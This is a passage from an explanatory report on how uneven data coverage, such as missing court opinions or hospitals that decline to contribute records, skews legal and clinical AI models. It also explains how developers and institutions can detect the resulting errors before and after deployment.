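The opinions on Westlaw and Lexis show less of the courts' work than PACER's full record does, even though both services can afford PACER's fees. *Mapping the Iceberg* (Boyd, Kim and Schlanger, 2020) used data from a research project on employment discrimination lawsuits to compare three views of the federal district courts. These were the opinions in published volumes, the larger set on Westlaw or Lexis, and the full record on PACER. The cases and motions that researchers could see varied enormously by source. The lawsuits were already years old in 2020, so coverage of newer cases may be different.

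Litigants' apparent success rates could also depend on the source of the records. A case that settles early may never produce an opinion, but a contested motion to dismiss often does. In an invented example, workers bring 1,000 discrimination cases, and the chance that a case has an opinion online depends on how it ends.

| Outcome | All cases | Chance of an opinion online | Cases in the database |
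|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| Employer won | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| Worker won | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Seventy percent of the cases settled, but only 35 percent of those in the database did. Among cases that did not settle, employers won 67 percent overall and 77 percent in the database. A tool trained on the database would lead a worker to expect a judgment, probably for the employer, when the most likely result is a settlement, and collecting more opinions of the same kind would not correct this.

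Boyd and colleagues found that the choice of source could also affect whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties appear to decide differently. A company selling predictions about particular judges faces the same problem, because its predictions may reflect which rulings those judges write up.

Opinions could also be concentrated in a few courts. Suppose three districts close 9 percent of all cases but write a third of the opinions, about five times as many per case as the other districts. If a developer weights each opinion equally, those three courts supply a third of the training data. This may matter little for learning general legal principles, if their judges reason much as others do, but it matters more for a tool meant to predict how a particular court handles its cases.

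The judiciary's research centre publishes a free database of federal cases, without their documents, that researchers can use to measure these gaps. Like the Belgian cancer registry, it covers the whole population, so researchers can compare a collection against it. Gelbach warns that it records only how each case began and ended, and that some of its outcome codes may be wrong.

Merritt McAlister's *Missing Decisions* (2021) found that significant numbers of federal appeals court decisions also never appear on Westlaw or Lexis. An appeal normally ends with at least a short written order, so many of these gaps must exist because the courts did not pass the decisions on or the companies did not collect them.

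Companies leave out some records deliberately. Lex Machina, which sells statistics about judges, lawyers and lawsuits, excludes prisoner petitions, in which prisoners, many without a lawyer, challenge their convictions or living conditions. Its data could therefore omit a sizeable part of the caseload in a district with several large prisons, even if the judges there wrote opinions in those cases and the court gave every researcher free access.

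These gaps come from different people's decisions, and a developer's chance of filling them varies.

| Decision | Who makes it | What is missing | Can a developer still get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a fee waiver | Court | Free copies for a researcher | Yes, by paying PACER |
| Write no opinion | Judge | The reasons for a ruling, or any ruling at all | No, although the docket shows the steps in the case |
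| Leave out a decision or type of case | Database company | Those records in its product | Usually, from the court or PACER |

Only the fee waiver involves institution-level consent, and a court that denies one still leaves the record available at full price. A judge who writes a one-line order is managing a workload and may never think about AI. Persuading courts to grant more waivers would therefore help researchers study litigation, but the cases that settled would still have no opinions.

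### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Publishers can also refuse to license the material they add to court opinions. Editors at Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, write headnotes (short summaries of an opinion's points of law) and sort them under a numbered index of topics. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Ross Intelligence, a startup building an AI search engine for law, asked to license Westlaw's content for training. Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then got training data from LegalEase, a company whose memos paired legal questions with answers and drew on Westlaw's headnotes.

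Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copyright infringement. Judge Stephanos Bibas had earlier left the main questions to a jury, but the ABA Journal reported that on 11 February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He also ruled that its copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross wanted to use them for a very similar purpose, in direct competition with Westlaw.

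The Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. It matters here because a headnote may closely follow the sentence it summarizes. The appeal covered only part of the dispute, so the ruling did not end the lawsuit.

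Nobody owns court opinions, so Thomson Reuters' refusal did not cut Ross off from any court's opinions. Ross lacked the labels a search engine needs to learn from, which headnotes provide by linking a point of law to the passage that supports it. Thomson Reuters can still train its own products on the headnotes, so its refusal affects which company can build a tool more than which courts the tool covers.

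The refusal could still skew coverage indirectly. A startup without a licence might pay lawyers to write its own summaries, starting with New York and California, where it has the most customers. Its search engine would then work better there than in Wyoming, even though no Wyoming court had refused to share its records. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* provides no evidence that this happened, because the dispute concerned ownership and fair use, not the accuracy of Ross's answers in different places.

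### Selective publication in China

Courts in other countries also publish selectively. Chinese courts must post most judgments on a national website, with exceptions such as cases involving state secrets. *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman et al., 2020) studied more than a million documents from Henan province and found that courts there had posted judgments in roughly half of all cases in 2014, though the share varied considerably from court to court. A missing judgment may fall under an exception, or the court may have failed to post it. A model trained on the website would learn more from the courts that complied most fully.

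In 2019, France banned analytics based on information about judges, as Gelbach notes. A public French judgment can therefore be off limits to a tool that predicts how the judge who wrote it will rule.

### Errors by court and by place

Researchers have found that legal AI makes more mistakes about some courts and places than others, as would be expected from uneven coverage. Most have studied hallucinations, or false statements about the law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with verifiable questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Error rates also differed among the regional appeals courts.

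All four models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. The pattern by court level is consistent with thin coverage of district courts, but repetition in the training data is a simpler explanation. Lawyers, journalists and students write about Supreme Court decisions constantly, so the same case appears many times in the training data, while a typical district court opinion may appear once. The study's cases came from published volumes, so the models often made mistakes about opinions that were already public.

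Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, tested whether errors depend on where the user lives. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, 25 each about housing, employment, family law, and crime or traffic. They removed clues to the original location and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to name a law that supported its answer and summarize it. The leading chatbots used these models in late 2024, but their makers have since replaced all three.

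Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and kept the most common answer, to reduce the effect of chance. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the cited law and checked whether the summary was accurate. They counted a wrong subsection as a minor hallucination and a summary with more serious faults as a major one. The table shows the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
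|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 58% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 49% | 63% |
| All three | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All three, major hallucinations only | 24% | 37% | 46% |

The overall differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Major hallucinations were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles, so the gap involved serious errors, not just misnumbered subsections. The ranking of the cities varied by model, though, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on London than on Sydney.

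Curran and colleagues did not try to establish the cause, but they suggest that models learn more about laws that more people write about. Their Australian results fit this. The models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 33 times, with a hallucination rate of 39 percent. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales, 32 times and never summarized it accurately. On employment questions overall, the hallucination rate was 41 percent for Sydney and 43 percent for Los Angeles, so the gap between the two cities disappeared in a field that national law dominates in Australia.

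Population can't fully explain the results, because the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles even though England has more people than California. How each place organizes its law may also matter. The Los Angeles answers cited 37 laws, many of them large state codes, while the London answers cited 78. A model has fewer names and section numbers to confuse when one family code covers most family disputes. But the Sydney answers cited only 62 laws and had more errors than London's, so this doesn't explain the ranking either. The Reddit forum is also mostly American, and its users' problems may suit American law better even without the place names.

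Court records played almost no part in the test. Statutes, regulations and other written codes were the basis for 88.5 percent of the answers, and case law for 1.4 percent. Legislatures and governments publish those codes, and no court can withhold them by refusing a fee waiver. The differences between the cities therefore show that legal AI can be less reliable in some places, but they reveal little about the effect of missing court decisions.

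### Errors when the text is available

Legal AI can make errors even when it has the full text of the law. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. The tools were Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, the survey function in Lexis+ AI, and STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped build. The researchers asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 American states and compared the answers with a survey by government lawyers.

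| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI came close to answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 50 percent, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. On questions about whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, for example, Lexis+ AI missed Alabama's law, and Westlaw AI reported an Alaska law that doesn't exist.

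The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The government survey had also missed some real laws, and Afane and colleagues focused their corrections on STARA's apparent errors, so some answers they marked wrong for Westlaw or Lexis may have been right. But the two companies with the largest legal collections had the least accurate tools in the test, and no institution had withheld the statutes from them. Many of the errors came from failing to find a provision, confusing related legal concepts or misreading an exception.

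### What would link errors to a refusal?

None of these studies shows that a court's refusal made a model less accurate. Dahl and colleagues compared levels of court and regions, Curran and colleagues compared cities, and Afane and colleagues compared tools. The coverage studies measured what was missing but did not train a model on it. Combining the two kinds of study does not show it either, because a district with few opinions online may also have fewer cases, less press coverage and more unusual local rules, which could also affect accuracy.

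Courts would be a better place than hospitals to test the link between consent and model errors, because researchers can buy records from courts that refuse them free access. When a hospital refuses, its records are usually unavailable for both training and testing. With enough money, a research team could train one model on records from the courts that granted fee waivers and another on the same number of records drawn from all the courts, then compare how well the two models predict rulings in later cases at the courts that refused.

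Suppose 34 courts refuse and 60 agree. The first model gets 70 percent of the later rulings right at the 34 courts, and the second gets 76 percent, so leaving those courts out lowered accuracy by 6 points. As with the three groups of rural hospitals, the team could then leave out 34 of the willing courts at random. If that lowered accuracy by only 3 points, the other 3 points would come from whatever sets the refusing courts apart. The team would have to match the two groups for caseload and types of case, since a court may refuse because it is busy.

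Such an experiment would measure how refusals affect a model trained on PACER records. To study commercial chatbots, researchers would also need to know which court records the developers used, but Curran and colleagues could not see the training data of any model they tested. A court that refused every researcher might still be well represented in a chatbot's training data if a company had paid for its records or users had uploaded them to RECAP.

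## How can developers detect the errors before release?

Developers can run five tests for selection bias before releasing a model. The least demanding requires only a list of hospitals, and the most demanding requires running the model at hospitals that gave no data. Each test can miss errors that another would find, and all of them work worst for institutions that refuse any contact with the developer.

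### Comparing contributors with the target population

The developer lists every institution where it expects people to use the model, groups them by type, region, size and practice, and calculates the share of each group that contributed data. The table shows this for the example of 100 hospitals, with further invented figures.

| Group of hospitals | In the target population | Contributors | Share that contributed |
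|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Community | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Rural | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Seldom book follow-up appointments | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Small, rural and seldom book follow-up | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Each trait appears in some contributing hospitals, but the combination in the last row appears in none. A model trained on data from these 41 hospitals therefore has no examples from the kind of place where a missing appointment can mean there is no clinic nearby. The table should include combinations of traits, at least for groups that make up a large part of the target population. It should also give the reason for each absence, if the organizers recorded it, to distinguish hospitals that refused from those that nobody asked.

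Public lists of hospitals usually give type, size and region, but information about their practices is harder to find. A developer can use stand-ins, such as the share of patients who get a particular test, or send a short questionnaire to a sample of non-contributors. Eichhorn and colleagues used stand-ins to look for social differences between the German hospital network and the whole country. They had no data on education or income, so they compared how often hospitals recorded obesity and disorders related to alcohol and drugs, which are linked to social position. Comparing how often doctors order certain scans would similarly give some indication of differences in practice.

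Many published studies don't report enough for even a basic comparison of their patients with the target population. Chauhan and colleagues cite a review of 152 prediction model studies, 63 of which either had patients who did not represent that population or gave too little information to check.

The table shows where the training data are thin, but not whether the model makes mistakes there. The model may work well at a type of hospital that contributed little data if patients there resemble patients elsewhere. It may also fail at a well-covered type if the few hospitals that joined differ from the others of that type.

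### Holding out whole institutions

To estimate performance at an unfamiliar institution, the developer can leave each contributor out of training in turn:

1. Remove all of one institution's records.
2. Train the model on the other institutions.
3. Test it on the institution that was left out.
4. Repeat until every institution has been left out once.
5. Report the average result, the spread between institutions and the worst one.

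The developer then trains the final model on all the records. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call this internal-external cross-validation. They prefer it to splitting the patients at random into training and test sets, which wastes data and which researchers often mistake for a strength. They also suggest using it to find institutions where the model does badly and to investigate why. One response they mention is to drop such an institution and build a new model. If the institution resembles many non-contributors, dropping it would make the selection bias worse.

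Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well this method predicts performance at a new place. They used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and treated each source in turn as the new one. They used the other four sources to estimate how well a model would do there, in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixed the recordings from all four sources and tested on a random quarter at a time, while leave-source-out cross-validation tested on one whole source at a time. They then trained a model on all four sources, tested it on the fifth and compared its actual AUC with each estimate. The table gives each method's average error across the five sources. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

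| Type of model | Error, ordinary method | Error, leave-source-out | Spread of leave-source-out errors (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | under +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Leaving out whole sources removed most of the optimism on average, but a single estimate could still be far off. For the residual network, the errors typically differed from their average by about 0.14, more than the bias the method removed. With so few sources, each round also trains on noticeably less data than the final model, which can make the estimates too pessimistic. Three of the five sources were Chinese, so when one of them was left out, the training data still included two from the same country.

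An average across institutions can hide a poor result at one of them. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) left out each of eight Alzheimer's research centres in turn. The model ranked patients by how soon they would reach the outcome about equally well across centres, scoring between 0.904 and 0.968, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its predictions of where each patient's trajectory started explained 32 percent of the variation on average, but the figure ranged from 3 percent at one centre to 62 percent at another.

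The lowest ranking score, 0.904, came from the largest centre, which supplied 41 percent of the patients. Leaving it out removed much of the training data, so the low score may reflect the smaller training set more than that centre's patients.

The range of results also matters when developers test models between pairs of institutions. Burkhart and colleagues found that decision trees lost an average of 0.079 in AUC at other centres, but individual losses ranged from 0.058, when a model trained on the Boston records was tested at Northwestern Medicine, to 0.115, when one trained at the University of Chicago was tested in Boston.

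Calibration can also look reassuring on average. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins, which researchers tested on 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The overall ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.02, close to the ideal of 1. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.32, so even on average the model could have been predicting about a fifth too few cases or a third too many.

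Large hospitals can also dominate an average. Suppose a model catches 85 percent of cases at one hospital with 10,000 patients and 70 percent at each of nine hospitals with 200. The average is 83 percent if every patient counts equally, but 71.5 percent if every hospital does. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) counted hospitals equally when it tested models on 626 stays at 20 hospitals that had taken no part in training. One of its models included a separate adjustment for each training hospital, which it could not use at the other 20 because it had not been trained on their data. Tests on new patients from the training hospitals would include the benefit of such adjustments, which hospitals that contributed no data would not get.

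Developers should choose which data to hold out based on where the model will be used. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) describes a model trained on four hospitals and tested on two others, chosen to represent a small and a medium-sized hospital. If a company plans to sell its model abroad, it should hold out whole countries. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, recommend stating the intended use before splitting the data. They call the difference between the test setting and the setting of intended use the "validation gap". By their count, only 13.9 percent of abstracts about clinical prediction models in 2025 described an external validation, although their keyword search may have missed some.

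Holding out one institution at a time takes little compute for a small model, but for a large one each round can be a major training run. Epic could divide 310 health systems into ten groups of 31 and hold out one group at a time, but it would still have to train Comet ten times. Even after every group has been held out, the model has been tested only at institutions that agreed to share their records.

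### Telling contributors' records from others

Developers can also test whether a classifier can distinguish contributors' records from those of other institutions. They label each record as contributor or non-contributor, train the classifier to predict the label, and measure its AUC on records it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, while a high AUC means the records differ. The features the classifier relies on suggest how they differ.

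Clinical records often differ greatly between sources. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of their five sources a heart recording came from, and it was right 97 percent of the time. Always guessing the largest source would have been right 42 percent of the time. Given only the diagnoses, the network was right 62.5 percent of the time, so the sources differed in which conditions they recorded as well as in their equipment. As with the pathology models, recognizing the source doesn't prove that a disease model will fail, but developers can use the result to decide where to check for errors.

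The classifier's main weakness is that it can't detect different outcomes for identical records. In the example of 100 hospitals, patients with one profile have the same recorded age, diagnoses and test results everywhere, so a classifier would score 0.5 on them, even though their risk of complications is 13.4 percent at the contributors and 19.5 percent at the non-contributors. The developer also needs outcomes to find this error. A non-contributor could supply them without releasing any records by reporting, for example, that 78 of its 400 patients with that profile had complications.

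The test also needs records from non-contributors, though not patient outcomes, and a hospital that refuses to share records for training may refuse to share them for testing too. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It rebuilds records like those it trained on fairly accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual a patient is. The developer can train the autoencoder once on contributors' data and send it to other hospitals, which can score their own patients without exchanging any records.

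Researchers studied 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They left out each hospital in turn, trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days, and measured its error at the fifth. The error was higher than in internal tests at four of the five hospitals. The researchers then gave more weight to patients at the left-out hospital who resembled those in the training data. This shrank or removed the gap at three of the four, which suggests that the gap at those hospitals came from a different mix of patients.

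At the fourth, which the study calls Hospital 5, much of the gap remained. Patients there may have had different outcomes from similar patients elsewhere, which a classifier can't detect. But only about 45 of the hospital's 1,672 patients died, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The hospital also reached the heart through the leg artery in 56 percent of cases, compared with 80 to 95 percent at the others, so there may have been too few comparable patients for the reweighting to work properly.

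A gap that disappears after reweighting is still a problem for the hospital where it was found. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that a model tested at Hospital 4 remains suitable for the four hospitals that supplied its training data, provided that software flags unusual patients. But these patients are part of Hospital 4's everyday caseload, and the model's errors were considerably higher for them. A developer planning to sell to hospitals that did not contribute data needs the unweighted result for Hospital 4's actual patients.

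### Late joiners and leavers

One way survey researchers estimate what people who don't answer would have said is to compare people who reply at once with those who reply only after several reminders. This assumes that reluctant participants resemble refusers more than eager ones do. Developers can similarly train a model on the institutions that joined first and test it on those that joined later.

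Suppose a model trained on hospitals that joined early predicts the right number of complications at other early joiners. Hospitals that joined after one reminder have 1.1 times as many complications as predicted, and those that joined after two have 1.25 times as many. This trend suggests that the model would also underestimate risk at hospitals that refused, where there might be more than 1.25 times the predicted number of complications. If the predictions were instead accurate in every group, large errors at the hospitals that refused would be less of a concern, though those hospitals could still differ from all the ones that joined.

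Comparing early and late joiners is useful only if the late joiners delayed because they were reluctant. A hospital that wanted to join but spent a year changing its software is no more like the refusers than an early joiner is, so the organizers should record why each institution was late. Results for the two groups may also differ because the late joiners' records come from later years, when treatments or definitions had changed. New members usually supply past records as well, so the developer can avoid this problem by testing both groups on patients from the same months.

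The brain tumour federation nearly ran this test with its six held-out sites, but those sites were slow to start rather than reluctant. Epic could run it on the health systems that joined Cosmos after April 2025, when Curiosity's training data end, but it would have to exclude patients whose records were already in the database through another member.

Institutions that withdrew can also stand in for those that refused, if their agreements let the developer keep using their earlier records. Their reasons for withdrawing matter, however. For example, most of the English general practices that left the GOLD database probably did so because they changed software, so testing a model on them would reveal little about practices that object to sharing.

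### Sending the model to sites that keep their data

In federated evaluation, the developer sends a finished model to other institutions, which run it on their own patients' data and return only the results. An institution that won't contribute training data may agree to this because it shares much less. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for federated evaluation. A committee defines the task and the performance measures, and each hospital prepares its data to match. The developer packages the model so that it runs the same way everywhere. The hospital runs it under human supervision, without needing a network connection, and can check the results before sending them.

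These results contain far less information than the updates that hospitals return in federated learning, so the risk to patients' privacy is much lower. The hospital still has to prepare its data, and *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* notes that the hospital's own staff must run each benchmark. Developers also take on a risk, because their model leaves their control. They can avoid this by offering only online access, but then hospitals would have to send patients' information to the developer's service, which some would refuse to do.

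The largest published trial of the method used MedPerf to test 41 models for outlining brain tumours at 32 institutions on six continents. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that the best model's median score was above 0.9 at most sites, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' outlines. Performance fell at several sites, however, and scores varied much more from site to site for the same model than they did between the best models, so choosing a different model would not have solved the problem. Failures occurred at institutions that had contributed training data as well as at those that had not, so they are not clear evidence of a participation gap.

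Such a test also takes a lot of work. In the trial, setting up the software took several weeks of emails and video calls, and five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because of problems with their graphics processors. An organizer reviewed 1,201 test cases and found serious errors in the experts' outlines for 125 of them. Excluding those cases did not significantly change the results, but at a single small hospital such errors could make a good model look bad.

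The organizers often could not tell why a model had failed, because privacy rules kept the scans and patient details at the hospitals. Federated evaluation can therefore show that a model fails at a site without showing whether the patients, scanners or labels there caused the failure.

### How little a few sites prove

A developer who tests a model at a handful of institutions and finds no failures has learned less than it may seem. Suppose a share p of all institutions would fail the test. If the developer picks n of them at random from a large population, the chance that every one passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures is:

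p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95 percent confidence, this is the largest share of failing institutions that the result can't rule out.

| Randomly chosen sites, all of which pass | Share of sites that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dayan and colleagues tested their COVID-19 model at three hospitals outside the training group. Even if they had picked those three at random from hospitals worldwide, the good results would not have ruled out failure at more than half of all hospitals. If one of ten tested sites fails, the range is wider than if none fail, and the true failure rate could be as high as 39 percent.

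The developer has to define failure before the test, for example as an AUC below 0.75 or a ratio of observed to expected cases above 1.25. Each site also needs enough cases to reveal a failure. If the test would detect only half of the failing sites because the others have too few patients, every limit in the table doubles. Then, even if ten sites showed no failure, as many as 52 percent of sites could still fail.

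### Test sites are volunteers too

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the test sites at random, but the developer can use only institutions that agree to take part. Federated evaluation requires less of them than training does, so some that refused to share data may agree to it, but it still depends on consent. The 32 institutions in the brain tumour trial came largely from an existing federation, so most had already shown that they were willing and able to take part in AI research.

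Good test results at volunteer institutions limit the plausible failure rate only among institutions that would volunteer. Suppose 40 percent of hospitals would agree to a test, and a model passes at all 59 chosen at random from that group. We can then be 95 percent confident that it would fail at no more than about 5 percent of the willing hospitals, but it could still fail at all of the other 60 percent. The overall share of failing hospitals could therefore be as high as 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 100 = 62 percent. Testing every willing hospital could lower that limit only to 60 percent.

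The developer can do better by drawing the sample before asking anyone to take part. It picks 59 institutions at random from the list it made for the composition table and invites each to run the test. If 45 accept and pass while 14 refuse, it knows exactly how many results are missing. Counting all 14 refusals as failures gives a worst-case limit of about 35 percent on the failure rate in the whole target population. This is far weaker than 5 percent, but it also covers institutions that refuse.

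The developer can then narrow the range by picking seven of the 14 refusers at random and offering to pay for staff, prepare the data or accept only a count of outcomes. If all seven agree and pass, the worst case looks much less likely. If they fail more often than the first 45 did, that is direct evidence that non-volunteers are different. The developer can also sample extra institutions from the groups that contributed least, such as small rural hospitals, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the overall failure rate.

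Courts are easier to sample than hospitals because a developer doesn't need their permission. The developer could pick 59 of the 94 federal district courts at random and buy records of recent cases from PACER, including those of courts that refuse fee waivers. If a tool that predicts rulings passed at all 59, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it would fail at no more than two of the 94. If the tool failed at three courts, the chance that the sample included none of them would be (35/94) × (34/93) × (33/92), or 4.9 percent.

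## How can an institution that gave no data detect the errors in use?

An institution that gave no data can detect a model's errors by comparing the model's output with what happens to its own patients or clients. It can do this without releasing any records, but it needs staff time and enough cases, and small institutions are short of both.

The rural hospital in the readmission example discharges about 100 adults a month, and the model gives low scores to very sick patients who go home without a follow-up appointment. If the developer didn't test the model on similar hospitals before release, the hospital's staff have no reason yet to distrust the scores.

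### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the scores without showing them to staff. Hiding the scores keeps them from changing the outcomes. If the nurse could see them, she would phone the high-risk patients, some of those patients would stay out of hospital as a result, and the model would seem to have overestimated their risk. The rural hospital's trial could run like this:

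1. Before it starts, staff list the patient groups to check and decide how large an error would stop the launch.
2. The software scores every adult at discharge, using only the information that would be available at that moment in normal use.
3. The hospital stores each score and hides it from everyone who treats patients.
4. Staff wait until 30 days after the last discharge and record who went back into hospital.
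5. They compare the scores with the outcomes.

Step 4 should include readmissions to other hospitals. A patient who gets worse at home may go straight to a city hospital. If the rural hospital counts only patients who return to its own wards, the model's underestimate will look smaller than it is.

A silent trial can catch a complete failure. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

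Large hospitals collect cases much faster than small ones. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial that covered 1,052 admissions in six months to the heart services of Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The rural hospital would discharge about 600 adults in that time, for all conditions. It would also have little official advice to follow, because healthcare has no formal guidance on silent trials, according to a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

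Even a good result doesn't prove that using the scores would help patients. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge a model by its effect on patients, which randomized trials measure best, though they are expensive.

### Comparing expected and observed events

The rural hospital adds up the predicted risks of the patients in a group to get the expected number of readmissions. The table shows invented results after six months. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio.

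| Group | Patients | Expected | Observed | Observed ÷ expected | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up appointment | 250 | 45 | 42 | 0.93 | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| No appointment | 350 | 35 | 63 | 1.80 | 1.44 to 2.25 |
| All | 600 | 80 | 105 | 1.31 | 1.10 to 1.56 |
| On dialysis (also counted above) | 20 | 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 0.77 to 2.93 |

To find each interval, the hospital divides and multiplies the ratio by:

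exp(1.96 × √((1 − r)/O))

Here O is the number of observed readmissions and r is the share of the group that was readmitted. For patients without an appointment, O is 63 and r is 0.18, so the factor is 1.25.

The model underestimates risk by almost half for patients without an appointment and is roughly right for patients with one. If the hospital looked only at the overall figure for all patients, it might raise every predicted risk by 31 percent. Patients with an appointment would then have an average predicted risk of 23.6 percent when the true figure is 16.8, and patients without one would have 13.1 percent when the true figure is 18. Retraining the model on local records could correct the predictions for each group separately.

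The hospital found the error because somebody thought to separate patients by appointment. If it had compared only men with women, or older patients with younger ones, every ratio might have been close to 1.3. Whoever chooses the groups should therefore know how the hospital's practice differs from a large city hospital's.

### How many events a check needs

Statisticians commonly advise validating a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and using at least 200 of each to draw a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk. When the outcome is rare, the interval around a ratio of observed to predicted events of 1 runs from about 0.82 to 1.22 with 100 events, 0.68 to 1.48 with 25, and 0.54 to 1.86 with 10. The dialysis patients in the table had six readmissions, so the model could be overestimating their risk slightly or underestimating it by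 nearly two-thirds.

The rural hospital reached 100 readmissions in six months, but it would need more than nine months to reach 100 among patients without an appointment and more than 14 months among those with one. Rarer outcomes take far longer to accumulate. In the test of Epic's second sepsis model, 2.2 percent of patients at the Cleveland health system had sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 100 admissions a month would need almost four years to see 100 cases, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

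A hospital can catch a large error with much less data. After two months, about 117 patients would have left without an appointment. If they were readmitted at the same rate, the hospital would see 21 readmissions where the model predicted 11.7. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions would run from 1.22 to 2.65, which excludes 1. But the more groups a hospital checks, the more false alarms it will get. Even if a model is accurate for all 20 groups a hospital checks, about one will have an interval that excludes 1.

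Small hospitals could also combine their counts without sharing records. Five hospitals like this one would together see 100 readmissions among patients without an appointment in about two months. But if having no appointment meant something different at one of the five, the combined ratio could hide that difference.

### Monitoring after launch

Once staff can see the scores, the hospital can monitor the model's inputs, its alerts, how staff respond to them and what happens to patients.

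The hospital can get the earliest warning by monitoring the model's inputs and alerts, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Each month it can check whether a test result is missing more often than before, or whether typical values have jumped because the laboratory changed its units. Suppose the model flagged 100 of the 600 patients in the silent trial, or 17 percent, and later flags 25 of the 100 patients discharged in one month. That is more than chance would usually produce, so either the patients are sicker or something in the data has changed. The model can also become less accurate when its inputs look steady. If a specialist clinic opened nearby, a missing appointment would no longer mean the same thing, even if the records looked the same.

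Clinicians' decisions are another source of evidence, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* suggests recording when staff edit, override or reject a model's output. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has a pilot called WISeR in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests and human review raised the approval rate to 84 percent, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

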